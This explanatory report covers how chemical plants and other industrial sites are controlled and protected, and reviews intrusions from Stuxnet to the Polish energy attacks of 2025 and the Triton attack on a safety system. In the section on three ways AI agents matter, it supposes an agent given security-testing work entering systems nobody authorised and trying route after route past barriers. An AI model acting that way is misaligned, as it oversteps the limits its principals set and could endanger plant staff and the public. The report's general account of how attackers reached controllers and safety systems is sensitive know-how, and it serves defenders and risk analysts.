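# Autonomous AI agents as a threat to industrial safety systems

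## How a chemical plant is controlled and kept safe

Chemical plants, water works and power stations run on networked computers that open valves, start pumps and switch breakers. Where the process could kill people, companies usually install separate equipment that stops the process before an accident can develop. AI agents are language models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. They can affect the safety of these plants because they can break into computer systems, and because a company may give them work inside its own industrial networks. How much harm can follow depends largely on the safeguards that prevent an accident when a controller gives the wrong commands.

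Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office information technology (IT). *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, defines the term broadly enough to include lifts, door locks and heating in large buildings if a programmable system runs them. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs an industrial process, and consists of the controllers, the operators' screens and the servers behind them.

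### One vessel and its pressure

When steam heats a liquid in a closed steel vessel, the pressure rises as the liquid gets hotter. A plant might run the vessel at 6 bar if it was built to withstand 10 bar (these figures are invented).

A sensor on the vessel measures the pressure and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the set point, here 6 bar, and closes a valve on the steam line slightly if the pressure is too high or opens it slightly if the pressure is too low. This control loop repeats for as long as the process runs, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. The controller is often a programmable logic controller, or PLC, a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors. A large plant has many local controllers, and a supervisory computer sends them their set points. The system that keeps the plant within its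 normal operating limits is called the basic process control system, whatever hardware it uses.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) notes in *Control systems*, its guidance for sites with major accident hazards, that companies install process control mainly for economic reasons. HSE does not let a company claim that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. It also wants assessors to treat such a failure as a possible cause of an accident and never to count the control system as a safeguard.

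Suppose the steam valve sticks open and the pressure climbs. At 7 bar an alarm sounds on the operator's screen. The operator can see the pressure, change the set point, or put the loop into manual mode and move the valves directly. A person who understands the process can deal with faults that nobody programmed for, but people under stress are not very reliable. HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system an operator fails to take the right action about one time in ten, and allows a figure of one in a hundred only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. In a serious upset, dozens of alarms may sound together, and the operator may miss the one that matters. If the alarm relies on the same sensor and controller as the control loop, a false reading can also cause both the controller and the operator to respond wrongly.

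If the pressure reaches 8.5 bar, the safety instrumented system (SIS) closes its own shut-off valve on the steam line, using its own pressure sensors and logic. Engineers often fit three sensors and require two of them to detect high pressure before the system trips, so that a single broken sensor can neither block a shutdown nor cause one. After a trip, the valve normally stays shut until a person resets it. According to HSE, the valves and other devices that carry out the final action are frequently the least reliable part of the system.

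If the shut-off valve sticks as well, the pressure reaches 10 bar and lifts a relief valve, which vents the vessel. A plain spring-loaded relief valve contains no software and needs no signal, but it can still fail, and it may not close fully after opening. If the vessel still leaks or bursts, a bund (a wall or bank around it) holds the spilled liquid. Emergency response follows, with fire crews, evacuation and hospitals. The OECD asks company leaders to plan for emergencies up to the credible worst case.

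A layer of protection is a safeguard that can by itself stop a hazardous event from developing. Engineers estimate how often accidents will happen by combining the failure probabilities of independent layers, but the estimate holds only if those layers are working. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, describes a 1999 accident at an alumina plant in *Safety is built in layers. Make sure they are in place* (2019). An electrical failure sent the pressure in a slurry system far above its limit. Operators had put the pressure control in manual so that they could push the slurry through before it solidified. Someone had bypassed the high-pressure interlock, which was meant to stop them exceeding the design pressure, and staff had disabled relief valves that leaked after earlier openings. A vessel ruptured, and the blast and hot caustic liquid injured 29 people.

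No attacker took part in that accident. The three safeguards were physically separate, but all of them had been disabled for the same reason, to keep the slurry moving. An engineer who multiplied their failure rates together would therefore have underestimated the risk.

### Safe states and false trips

A safety system brings a plant to its safe state, usually a shutdown. For the vessel, this means the steam is off and the contents are cooling. Designers try to make equipment go to this state when something breaks. For example, compressed air holds the shut-off valve open against a spring, so the spring closes the valve if air, power or signal is lost. Many failures of the SIS itself therefore cause an unneeded shutdown without harming the vessel.

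Some processes cannot be made safe by switching everything off. A reaction that gives off heat keeps heating the reactor after the steam is shut off, and may need cooling water, stirring or an injected chemical to bring it under control. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting the power or closing a valve, from this active protection, which works only while its electricity, water and pumps keep running.

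Even a safe shutdown is expensive. Operators of continuous processes often schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and a sudden one means lost production and sometimes lost product in the pipes. When the plant supplies water or electricity, customers suffer too. An intruder who can only trip a plant can therefore still do economic damage. False trips also reduce safety indirectly, because staff who have experienced several are tempted to bypass the safeguard. As a rule of thumb, CCPS expects a real process demand on a safeguard less than once a year, and treats more frequent activations as a sign that the process design may be flawed.

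The stuck steam valve illustrates the case for keeping the SIS separate from ordinary control. If one computer ran both the control loop and the shutdown, a single fault could drive up the pressure and disable the protection at the same time. Engineers therefore traditionally built the SIS as a stand-alone system with no network link to anything else. Some manufacturers now sell integrated control and safety systems, in which the two exchange data or even share a device. These products must still meet IEC 61511, the international standard for an SIS, and they let operators see the safety system's condition on their ordinary screens. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (2018) reported that many plants by then had control and safety on a common network. The article followed the attack known as Triton, in which intruders reached a safety controller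 in the Middle East.

Safety systems have lost some of the isolation that protected them, partly because companies want to avoid costly false trips. To predict these trips, companies collect data from across the plant. Allen (2022), an engineer at the automation firm ABB, warns in *Cyber Security* that this data collection has linked safety controllers to wider networks and exposed them to new threats.

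### From the office to the valve

Engineers commonly describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partner agencies in six other countries. This version adds a row for the buffer zone.

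| Level | Equipment | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Email, orders, accounts |
| Buffer zone | Servers that pass data between office and plant | A copy of the production records |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The database of past pressures |
| 2 | Local supervision | The operator's screen and alarms |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC on the steam valve |
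| 0 | Field devices | The pressure sensor and the valve |

Segmentation divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the next. Stouffer and colleagues advise owners to let each level communicate only with its neighbours, so that an office computer at level 4 can never contact a PLC directly. The plant and office networks meet in the buffer zone, or demilitarised zone. Plant systems send their data to a server there, office staff read the data from that server, and firewalls on each side block any traffic that would pass straight through. Where data only need to flow out of the plant, an owner can replace the firewall with a unidirectional gateway, which passes traffic in one direction only.

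Engineers program the plant's controllers from a computer called the engineering workstation. Someone at an operator's screen can change a set point only within the limits the controller enforces, but someone at an engineering workstation can rewrite those limits. Engineers also need a workstation to load the logic onto safety controllers, so even a well-separated safety instrumented system (SIS) has at least one computer that can alter it.

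Decades ago a plant needed little of this protection because its controllers ran on special hardware, used the maker's proprietary protocols and connected to nothing outside the plant. Then cheap standard networking replaced the proprietary systems, and managers wanted to see production figures from their desks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre lists more recent reasons for connecting plants in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, including real-time analytics, predictive maintenance, and remote monitoring and administration. Suppliers also want to diagnose faults without sending an engineer, which saves considerable money when a pumping station is hours from the nearest town.

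OT components commonly stay in service for 10 to 15 years, and some systems for more than 20, so a plant may connect an old controller to a modern network that its designers never expected. The controller may lack encryption or passwords, and its maker may have stopped issuing security updates. The NCSC warns that obsolete products raise the risk of severe incidents, even from attackers with little skill.

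HSE distinguishes three kinds of remote access: links that let an outside specialist only view the plant, links that let the specialist operate it, and links that let the specialist change its software. It asks owners to consider whether a fault could allow more than viewing over a view-only link. NCSC recommends that outsiders connect to an intermediary in the buffer zone, which relays an approved session to the equipment, and that owners open these connections only when needed. These are goals, and an old plant with several suppliers may be far from meeting them.

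### Safety and security

In an industrial plant, safety means protection from failures and mistakes, while security means protection from attackers, who can adapt. The *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, describes security as protecting the system from malicious people and safety as protecting people from a malfunctioning system. Managers often put the two in different departments and commonly told safety engineers explicitly to leave malicious acts out of their analysis.

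A safety engineer estimates how often a steam valve will stick open and how often a shut-off valve will fail to close, and finds that the two failures will rarely coincide. This reasoning is sound for unrelated mechanical faults, but an attacker who can reach the systems that operate both valves will cause both failures at once. IET notes that safety engineers often assess their controls as independent of one another, while an attacker may exploit several weaknesses in sequence to defeat the system's defences. Similarly, a second identical controller protects against random breakdown, but a software flaw that gives an attacker access to one will give access to the other.

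Past records are also less useful for predicting attacks than for predicting equipment failures. Ten years of maintenance logs give a decent estimate of how often a valve will stick next year, because the causes of sticking stay much the same. The likelihood of a successful attack can shift within weeks, as flaws become public and people package the methods into tools for others to use. In 2020, before capable AI agents existed, the IET described attacks spreading in this way from states with large resources to novices using other people's programs. The point applies with more force to AI agents, because a safety case that relies on expert attackers being rare weakens when expertise becomes easy to obtain.

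Security and safety teams also disagree about repairs. A security team that learns of a flaw wants to fix it at once, whereas a safety team wants to test the fix first, since a hurried change to a shutdown system could itself cause an accident. Both concerns are reasonable, but in a plant that stops once a year for maintenance, the disagreement can leave a known flaw open for months. The regulator HSE now counts the cyber security of control systems as part of a plant's overall safety.

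### Three ways an AI agent can matter

CISA defines AI agents broadly, as software that processes data, makes decisions and starts actions autonomously. This definition includes some software that contains no language model. The agents that matter most for intrusions are language models with access to tools such as a command line or a browser. They work through a long task by acting, reading the result and choosing the next action.

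An attacker can use such an agent to do work that would otherwise take skilled people time, such as studying a network, looking for weaknesses or writing software. This is a familiar security problem with a human adversary, though it is unclear how much the agent changes the speed of an attack and the skill it requires. An attacker who wants to burst the vessel must still get from the office network to the controllers and then defeat the SIS and the relief valve.

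An agent can also exceed its task. For example, an agent used to test the security of a company's office network might, in pursuit of that goal, enter systems that nobody authorised it to touch. This case fits poorly into the usual division between safety and security. It resembles a malfunction because nobody intends harm, but unlike a stuck valve, the agent can try one route after another until it gets past a barrier. Analysts will underestimate the risk if they assume faults are random or start by asking who would want to attack the plant.

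Lastly, AI that the plant itself installs can make mistakes. At levels 0 to 3, this AI typically consists of predictive models that flag failing equipment or advise operators, while language models are mostly used on the business side. CISA lists several ways it can go wrong. A model becomes less accurate when the process drifts away from the data it was trained on. False alarms distract operators, and operators who rely on the system too long may lose the skill to run the plant without it. Suppose a model recommends set points for the vessel, and nobody retrained it after a change of raw material. It recommends too high a pressure, and the operator accepts. Segmentation does not help, because the model is allowed on the network. An SIS that trips at 8.5 bar protects the vessel whatever the model recommends, provided the model has no way to change that limit.

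## Case reports: intrusions that reached industrial processes, 2010 to 2025

Before 2026, people broke into the computer systems of industrial plants with little or no help from AI. Their intrusions show which parts of the work were quick and which were slow. A tool that speeds up break-ins makes little difference if intruders already got in easily and then spent months learning how the plant worked.

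The table leaves out Triton, the attack on a safety controller. "Entry" means the intruders' first foothold and "effect" means the first disruption they caused.

| Case | Kind of entry | Entry to effect | Skill and staff inferred | Physical result | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, found 2010 | Removable drive, perhaps carried in unknowingly by staff | Probably months | Five to ten core developers for six months, plus support | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced; link unproven | Attackers' restraint; perhaps separate protection |
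| German steel mill, reported 2014 | Deceptive emails to office staff | Not published | Advanced, with detailed process knowledge | Massive damage at a blast furnace | Not published |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Deceptive emails | Six months or more | A coordinated team | Power cut of up to six hours | Crews worked switches by hand |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Office network | Months | Developers who knew grid equipment | Power cut of about an hour | Crews worked switches by hand; faulty attack code |
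| Ukrainian grid, 2022 | Not established | About four months | An experienced state team | Power cut of undisclosed size | Not published |
| Pipedream toolkit, 2022 | None known | No effect | Well-resourced developers | None | Discovery before use |
| Unitronics controllers, 2023 | Controllers left open to the internet | Not published | Low | Loss of automatic control at some water sites | Crews ran pumps by hand |
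| Lviv heating, 2024 | Internet-facing router | About nine months | Some knowledge of industrial protocols | Over 600 buildings without heat, for up to two days | Repair by staff |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Internet-facing remote access | Three weeks or more at some sites | Extensive OT and energy expertise | Remote control lost at 30 or more sites | Generators ran on without it |
| Large Polish heat plant, 2025 | Internet-facing remote access | About nine months, if one group did it all | As above | None | Security software stopped the file destruction |
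| Small Polish heat plant, 2025 | Private mobile network shared with other sites | 11 days | Not published | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly | Crew restored controllers from backups |

The evidence for these rows is very uneven. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, wrote two detailed technical accounts of the attacks there, the *Energy Sector Incident Report* and the *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The BSI, Germany's federal cyber security office, covered the steel mill case in a few paragraphs of its 2014 annual report and never named the plant.

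### What it took to damage machinery

Stuxnet was malicious software aimed at industrial controllers, and most analysts believe its target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The security company Symantec analyzed it and estimated in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) that a core team of five to ten people developed it over six months, or two and a half to five person-years of work. The estimate excludes managers, quality testers and the people who probably built test systems to mirror the target.

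Stuxnet's physical effect is less certain than its reputation suggests. According to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. But these centrifuges normally broke at rates of up to ten percent a year, and enriched uranium production rose over the same months. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the breakage but could not confirm that the plant used the motor-control equipment the code targeted. They also suggested that protection independent of the infected controllers may have saved some of the machines.

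Ralph Langner, a control-system security consultant, studied the code alongside the plant's design. His *To kill a centrifuge* describes an early version fitted so closely to Natanz that the slightest oversight by its makers, or any change to the plant's configuration, could have left it with no effect. Iran later changed several details of that configuration. Whoever wrote the code knew the plant's equipment in depth.

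Langner nevertheless argues that an attacker does not need the resources of a state. The target was unusual, but he considers the tactics generic and thinks others could learn them. Symantec's figure is for a first attempt, against a secret plant with no internet connection, so it does not contradict him. A later attacker with a published example and an easier target would need less. Still, in none of the later cases in the table did attackers try, as Stuxnet's makers did, to wear out machinery over many months without the operators noticing.

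The damage at the German steel mill was more obvious. The BSI reported that intruders moved from the office network into the production network, and that control components began to fail. Staff could not shut down a blast furnace in the normal way, and the plant suffered massive damage. The BSI said the intruders knew the controls and the production process in detail, but it did not publicly establish whether they meant to wreck the furnace. Switching everything off does not make a blast furnace safe, so an intruder could do great harm by breaking its controllers, without knowing much about making steel.

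### Shorter preparation in Ukraine

Attackers cut power in Ukraine in December 2015 through the control centres of distribution companies, and again a year later at a transmission substation, according to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*. Dragos is an American firm that investigates industrial intrusions and sells network monitoring. The 2015 attack affected 250,000 people, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*.

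American investigators concluded that the 2015 intruders had studied the companies' networks for at least six months. After the outage began, crews drove to substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours, long before engineers had repaired the control systems. In 2016 the attackers used software written for the attack, and the outage lasted about an hour. The analyst Joe Slowik later concluded that they had also tried to disable protective equipment, which could have led to lasting damage, but that the attempt failed because of errors in their code.

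The security firm Mandiant investigated a third outage, in October 2022, which coincided with Russian missile strikes. It dated the intrusion to June or earlier and judged that the attackers might have prepared the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months. It attributed the attack to Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence group that Western governments also blame for the earlier two. An experienced team may therefore have shortened its preparation considerably before capable AI agents existed.

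Pipedream, which American agencies and security firms disclosed in April 2022, was a set of tools that could attack several common makes of industrial controller. Investigators found it before anyone had used it, so the case is evidence of what malware developers can build, but not of how a plant would have withstood it.

The next two attacks were much simpler. In November 2023, intruders whom the US government linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over Unitronics controllers at water sites. Owners had left the devices reachable from the internet, often with the factory password or none. A water authority in Pennsylvania switched to manual operation and kept supplying its customers, but customers of a small scheme in the west of Ireland had no water for two days. In Lviv, Ukraine, attackers reached the district heating system through an exposed router. According to Dragos, they fed the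 system false temperature readings, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating in freezing weather in January 2024. The attackers had probably first got in about nine months earlier.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. A smaller heat plant, serving about 50,000 residents, came under attack the same morning, but the public did not learn of it until August 2026.

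At the wind and solar farms, the intruders damaged the equipment that grid operators use to monitor and control each site, some of it beyond repair in the field. Electricity kept flowing. SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* explains that most industrial devices continue in their last known state when they lose communication. CERT Polska found that the intruders had enough access to risk disrupting generation, but that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The intruders failed to break into operators' computers that had their own passwords instead of the common default, and those computers survived.

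CERT Polska traced suspicious activity at the large heat plant back to March 2025, including searches for industrial control systems, but could not fully confirm that the same people carried out the December attack. On 29 December the intruders launched a file-destroying program, which began running on more than 100 machines. Security software that monitors how programs behave detected the first changes and stopped it. The intruders tried a modified version the same day, which also failed.

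Some politicians have described the danger in stronger terms than the technical investigators. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that a senior minister spoke of coming "very close" to a blackout for almost 500,000 people. The UK government's announcement *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* also says 500,000 citizens could have lost electricity. Poland's prime minister, however, said the system was never at risk. CERT Polska's figure of nearly half a million refers to heat customers, and its analysis of the wind and solar farms does not support the claim of a near-blackout. Ministers may have had unpublished intelligence, but the public evidence better supports the lower estimate of the danger.

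According to CERT Polska, the intruders who attacked the smaller heat plant began searching the shared mobile network on 18 December and explored the plant's own network over the following week, including on Christmas Day. They began the attack at about 5:30 a.m. on 29 December. By about 7:00 they had stopped controllers and locked the staff out of them, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The crew began restoring the controllers from backups at about 7:30, although the intruders stayed in the network until after 10:00. No customer lost heat, but resetting the controllers during the recovery erased records that investigators later needed.

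CERT Polska found signs that a language model wrote part of the file-destroying program used in the attack on the manufacturer. One function differed in style from the rest and contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The function was apparently meant to run faster than overwriting whole files, but it ran more slowly. The program had nothing to do with controllers, and the AI seems to have given the attackers no advantage.

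### Elapsed time and working time

Most of these intruders got in by ordinary means, such as deceptive emails, exposed devices and weak passwords. Months often passed before they affected the process. The record partly supports the usual view that intruders gain access easily but take a long time to understand the plant. At the small Polish heat plant, the intruders tried and failed to reach some of the motor drives, most likely because they had not finished their reconnaissance. Dragos judged that the attackers in Poland had the skills to do more damage, but would have needed significant time to prepare for each site separately. It called the operation rushed but could not tell why.

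That judgement depends partly on who the attackers were. Dragos attributes the attack, with moderate confidence, to a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure largely matched that of a different group, and in July 2026 the UK and the EU blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of intrusions, lists both attributions. If the FSB was responsible, Electrum's earlier success in Ukraine is poor evidence of what these intruders could have done with more time.

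The work also takes less time than the months between entry and effect suggest, because an intruder can wait for winter, a missile strike or an order before using its access. At the large Polish heat plant, investigators saw activity from March to July and again late in the year. The two months that Mandiant estimated for Ukraine in 2022 and the 11 days at the small heat plant better indicate how quickly a capable team can work.

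In those 11 days, though, the intruders prepared only to stop equipment. Stopping a controller requires access to it but very little knowledge of what it controls. Bursting a pressure vessel would also require knowledge of its limits and a way past its safeguards. Hanrahan, a specialist quoted by Cyber Daily, said the Polish attack relied on extensive knowledge of OT and energy systems, not on the group's custom tools. By his account, expertise was the scarce resource, and he warned that other groups that have it could pose a similar risk.

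Staff on site often kept an outage short. Crews operated equipment by hand in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 and in Pennsylvania in 2023, and the crew at the small Polish heat plant reloaded its controllers within hours. Public accounts of most other cases contain too little about recovery to judge. Manual recovery is harder at normally unstaffed sites, such as the substations at the Polish wind and solar farms. It also cannot restore equipment that is already broken, as at the steel mill.

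### Control-loop mapping in 2025

If learning how a plant works is the slow part of an attack, attackers who do it in advance could later act much faster. Dragos (2026) reported that several groups had begun to do this in 2025 by mapping control loops, which means working out which sensor, controller and valve or motor belong together, and how a command travels from the operator's screen to the equipment.

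Between March and July 2025, a group that Dragos calls Kamacite scanned internet-facing industrial devices in the United States. It looked for operator screens, motor drives, meters and remote gateways, and Dragos inferred from this selection that the group was interested in whole control loops. A scan of this kind can identify a motor drive without revealing what the motor turns. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* notes that Dragos found no evidence that any of the scanning led to a successful break-in.

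By 2010, Symantec's analysts had recovered all of Stuxnet's controller code. They could see it setting certain addresses to certain numbers, but they could not tell from the code whether a number controlled a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt. They ended their announcement by asking for help from people who had programmed large industrial systems.

A second group, Voltzite, got much further. Dragos observed it inside victims' networks, taking configuration files and alarm data from engineering workstations and investigating which operating conditions would trigger a shutdown. Its victims included US pipeline operators. A third group, Azurite, stole network diagrams, alarm data and process information. Such documents describe a plant in the terms its engineers use, and Stuxnet's makers must have had something similar. AI may shorten this slow stage, because the documents are text and tables,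 which language models read quickly.

SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* concludes that disruption becomes "a question of timing rather than capability". This is plausible for a shutdown, but it does not follow for an explosion or a toxic release, because an attacker who knows where a protective system trips may still be unable to defeat it. Sivesind (2026), in *OT/ICS Report*, adds that some groups now specialise in breaking in and then hand over their access to industrial specialists, which reportedly cuts the time from breach to impact from weeks to days. The article gives no dated case. The 11 days at the small Polish heat plant show that such speed is possible, though CERT Polska described no handover there.

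### Why serious physical harm has been rare

No public account of these cases mentions a death, and only two of them, Stuxnet and the steel mill, involved heavy damage to production machinery. Serious harm may be rare because it is hard to cause. Stuxnet's cost and fragility support this explanation, as do the faulty code in Ukraine in 2016 and the unfinished reconnaissance in Poland. But the record would look much the same if capable attackers had held back, if victims had missed or concealed attacks, or if few people had tried.

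Langner's study contains the best evidence of restraint. Stuxnet's makers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once by letting the attack run on. Instead they monitored the machines closely and, in his reading, took great care to avoid catastrophic damage, which would have exposed the operation. Voltzite's behaviour also fits restraint, since it studied shutdowns but is not known to have caused one. Restraint explains less in Poland, where the attackers tried to destroy whatever they could reach in freezing weather. Where restraint does explain the lack of harm, past cases give no reason to expect the same outcome from less restrained attackers. AI agents could give some of those attackers abilities that until now mostly cautious states have had.

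Some intrusions are never disclosed or are mistaken for something else. The owner of the small Polish heat plant at first blamed the shutdown on maintenance contractors who were on site, and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. According to The Record, it could reconstruct the intrusion only because one router's event log survived a reset. Without the other attacks, the shutdown would probably have been recorded as a contractor's mistake. UNITED24 Media reported that Poland's security agency has since disclosed breaches at water treatment works in five towns during 2025.

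Few plants could rule out a similar mistake. Thirty percent of the incidents that Dragos investigated in 2025 began with staff noticing odd behavior, and in many of them nobody had recorded the network data needed to tell whether an intruder was responsible. Press accounts of Dragos' research say that less than ten percent of industrial networks have monitoring. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) gives 30 percent for networks with "visibility", perhaps by a looser definition. Dragos sells such monitoring and has an interest in the lower number, but by either figure most networks are unmonitored. Unrecognized intrusions are more likely to have caused small outages than disasters. A company can blame a tripped turbine on a contractor's error, whereas a large explosion brings in accident investigators, although even they may not think to look for an intruder.

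The number of attempts is probably small as well. Dragos tracks 26 groups that target industrial systems and counted 11 as active in 2025. In the same year, ransomware gangs, which encrypt a company's computers and demand payment, hit about 3,300 industrial organisations. Many of these attacks stopped production without touching a controller, because the plants depended on ordinary servers that the gangs had encrypted. Those gangs want money and have little reason to learn how a reactor works. Only a few teams worldwide may have both the motive and the knowledge to cause physical harm.

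With so few attempts, the lack of disasters is weak evidence that any single attempt would fail. The table cannot be used to estimate a success rate either, because intrusions usually become famous for having some effect, and nobody knows how many others had none. A task that needs years of specialist labour attracts few attempts, so if AI agents reduce that labour, the number of attempts could rise even if each one is no more likely to succeed.

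## Attacks on safety instrumented systems

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia put malicious software on its safety instrumented system (SIS), whereas the intruders in the cases above attacked equipment that runs or monitors a plant. Analysts call the software Triton, Trisis or HatMan. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), written at the research organisation MITRE, describes the attack as the first to target an SIS. The plant shut down twice but suffered no physical damage.

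### Two shutdowns at one plant

E&E News, an American energy news service, published the fullest public account in March 2019. It identified the plant as Petro Rabigh, a 3,000-acre refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea set up as a joint venture by Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical. The account rests on unpublished documents and on interviews, many of them anonymous. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), prepared for the US Department of Energy, names the same plant, but it draws on published sources and may only be repeating E&E News's identification. American prosecutors call the plant a "foreign refinery". Jeffries and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the company had not identified itself and that no outside party had identified it with confidence.

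The intruders had entered the company's office network by May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Signs that they had reached the safety system's engineering workstation date from about 23 May.

It is less clear how long they had been inside before that. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues wrote in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (April 2019) that the group spent almost a year in its target's networks before it reached such a workstation. Their employer, the security firm Mandiant, had investigated the Saudi case, but they drew on several investigations and did not say which plant they meant. Jeffries and colleagues apply the figure to the Saudi plant, while CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, applies it to a second victim. If Jeffries and colleagues are right, the intruders arrived around the middle of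 2016.

The attackers at first worked mostly on getting from the office network into the plant network and on keeping their access. Miller and colleagues found that the attackers also gained a foothold in the ordinary control system but did not use it to learn how the plant operated or to interfere with the process. Once they had access to the safety workstation, the attackers worked mainly on getting their own software to run on the safety controllers.

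On 2 June 2017 that software accidentally shut down one safety controller, and the refinery stopped for seven days. Specialists from Schneider Electric, the French company that made the controllers, ran tests on site and took the controller back to their laboratory. E&E News reports that they found nothing very unusual, and according to Idaho National Laboratory they attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure. The plant restarted, and the intruders had two more months to test their software.

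At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six safety controllers began a shutdown. The engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the outage lasted ten days.

Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000, which seems inconsistent with the complete shutdown it describes. E&E News reports annual company sales of more than $9 billion, or about $25 million a day, so the estimated loss is less than one hour's sales. E&E News also reports that the safety system stopped only part of the complex. Either most of the plant kept running, or the estimate omits most of the loss.

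### How investigators found the malware

After the second shutdown, the engineers searched more widely and noticed unusual traffic from the office network to workstations in the plant network. Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5 percent of the company. Julian Gutmanis, who led the investigation according to E&E News's sources, later described the plant as being in a "state of panic". At first nobody could rule out an insider. The team then found the Triton files and other malicious software whose origin it could not establish. It feared that the intruders had left programs that would activate when they lost their connection.

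The intruders realised in mid-August that the investigators had spotted them, and deleted traces of their work. When the company changed passwords and began to require a second login code, the intruders found a way to intercept the codes. Aramco's specialists could not get them out, so Petro Rabigh hired the American security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) adds that after the August attack the intruders broke into a file server again to collect information on how the plant had responded. On 14 December 2017, FireEye made the attack public without naming the victim.

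Other plants are more likely to repeat the June response than any other part of this incident. A supplier's engineer who has seen many safety controllers break and none hacked will reasonably look for a broken part. Before 2017 nobody had publicly reported an attack on an SIS. Jeffries and colleagues note that the company consulted cyber security specialists only after repeated failures, and recommend that operators learn to consider an attack whenever a system fails without explanation.

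Idaho National Laboratory argues that the company could have caught the intruders much earlier. It lists 41 signs that their preparations would have left before August, and judges 14 of them relatively easy to notice. It estimates that staff could have understood the attack in less than ten days if they had identified these. But the laboratory already knew what had happened when it made this estimate. Miller and colleagues found that the intruders routinely disguised their work as that of the company's administrators, so some of the signs would have looked innocent at the time. It is harder to answer the more modest criticism that nobody checked the network in June, when the plant had an unexplained shutdown of its most important safeguard.

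### Why the plant stopped

A safety controller monitors its own condition as well as the plant's. The controllers at the Saudi plant ran the same program on redundant processors and checked that the copies agreed. On 4 August this check failed, and the controllers went to their safe state by shutting down the process. The process had been running normally, so the engineers saw nothing wrong.

Whether other plants can count on such a check depends on why the attack failed. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. Jeffries and colleagues say the malware failed to get past the controller's internal security mechanisms, which suggests that those mechanisms would stop the next attacker too. The FBI's account is more convincing. It cites later investigations which found that the malware's design gave the intruders complete remote control of the SIS, and Jeffries and colleagues themselves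 report that researchers have confirmed the malware's capability in test environments. Checks between processors exist mainly to catch faulty hardware, and this one caught the intruders because they had made a mistake.

The Saudi controllers' fail-safe design turned the attackers' mistake into a shutdown, which cost money and exposed the intruders. A crash in an ordinary controller may instead leave a pump running or a valve open. Similar fail-safe designs will probably turn most clumsy attacks on safety controllers into outages. They offer much less protection against an attacker whose software works, because a safety controller that has lost its ability to trip looks just like a healthy one until the process needs it to trip.

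### The conditions that gave the intruders access

Although the shutdown resulted from an error by the intruders, the owner could have changed the conditions at the plant that allowed them access. Analysts from the consultancy ARC reported in Chemical Processing that the evidence pointed to several security lapses. The table lists the published findings with the precautions that followed from them.

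| Condition at the plant | Reported by | Precaution recommended afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A poorly configured firewall gave outsiders a foothold in the office network | E&E News | Reduce what outsiders can reach, and keep office systems updated |
| Weak separation between the safety system and other networks | Jeffries and colleagues; Chemical Processing | Put the safety system on an isolated network, with a one-way gateway for data it sends out |
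| The safety workstation stayed connected while the plant was running | Chemical Processing | Never connect it to any network except the safety network |
| Key switches on the safety controllers stayed in the "program" position | E&E News; Chemical Processing | Audit the keys, and show an alarm whenever a switch is in that position |
| Support staff did not recognise the first failure as an attack | Jeffries and colleagues | Train operators to suspect an attack, and plan whom to call |

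The intruders came through the control system, which the company had connected to the safety system in some way. In 2018, as the ARC analysts pointed out, the international standard for safety systems still allowed control and safety equipment to share a network. A plant could therefore have complied with the standard and still been open to attack by the same route.

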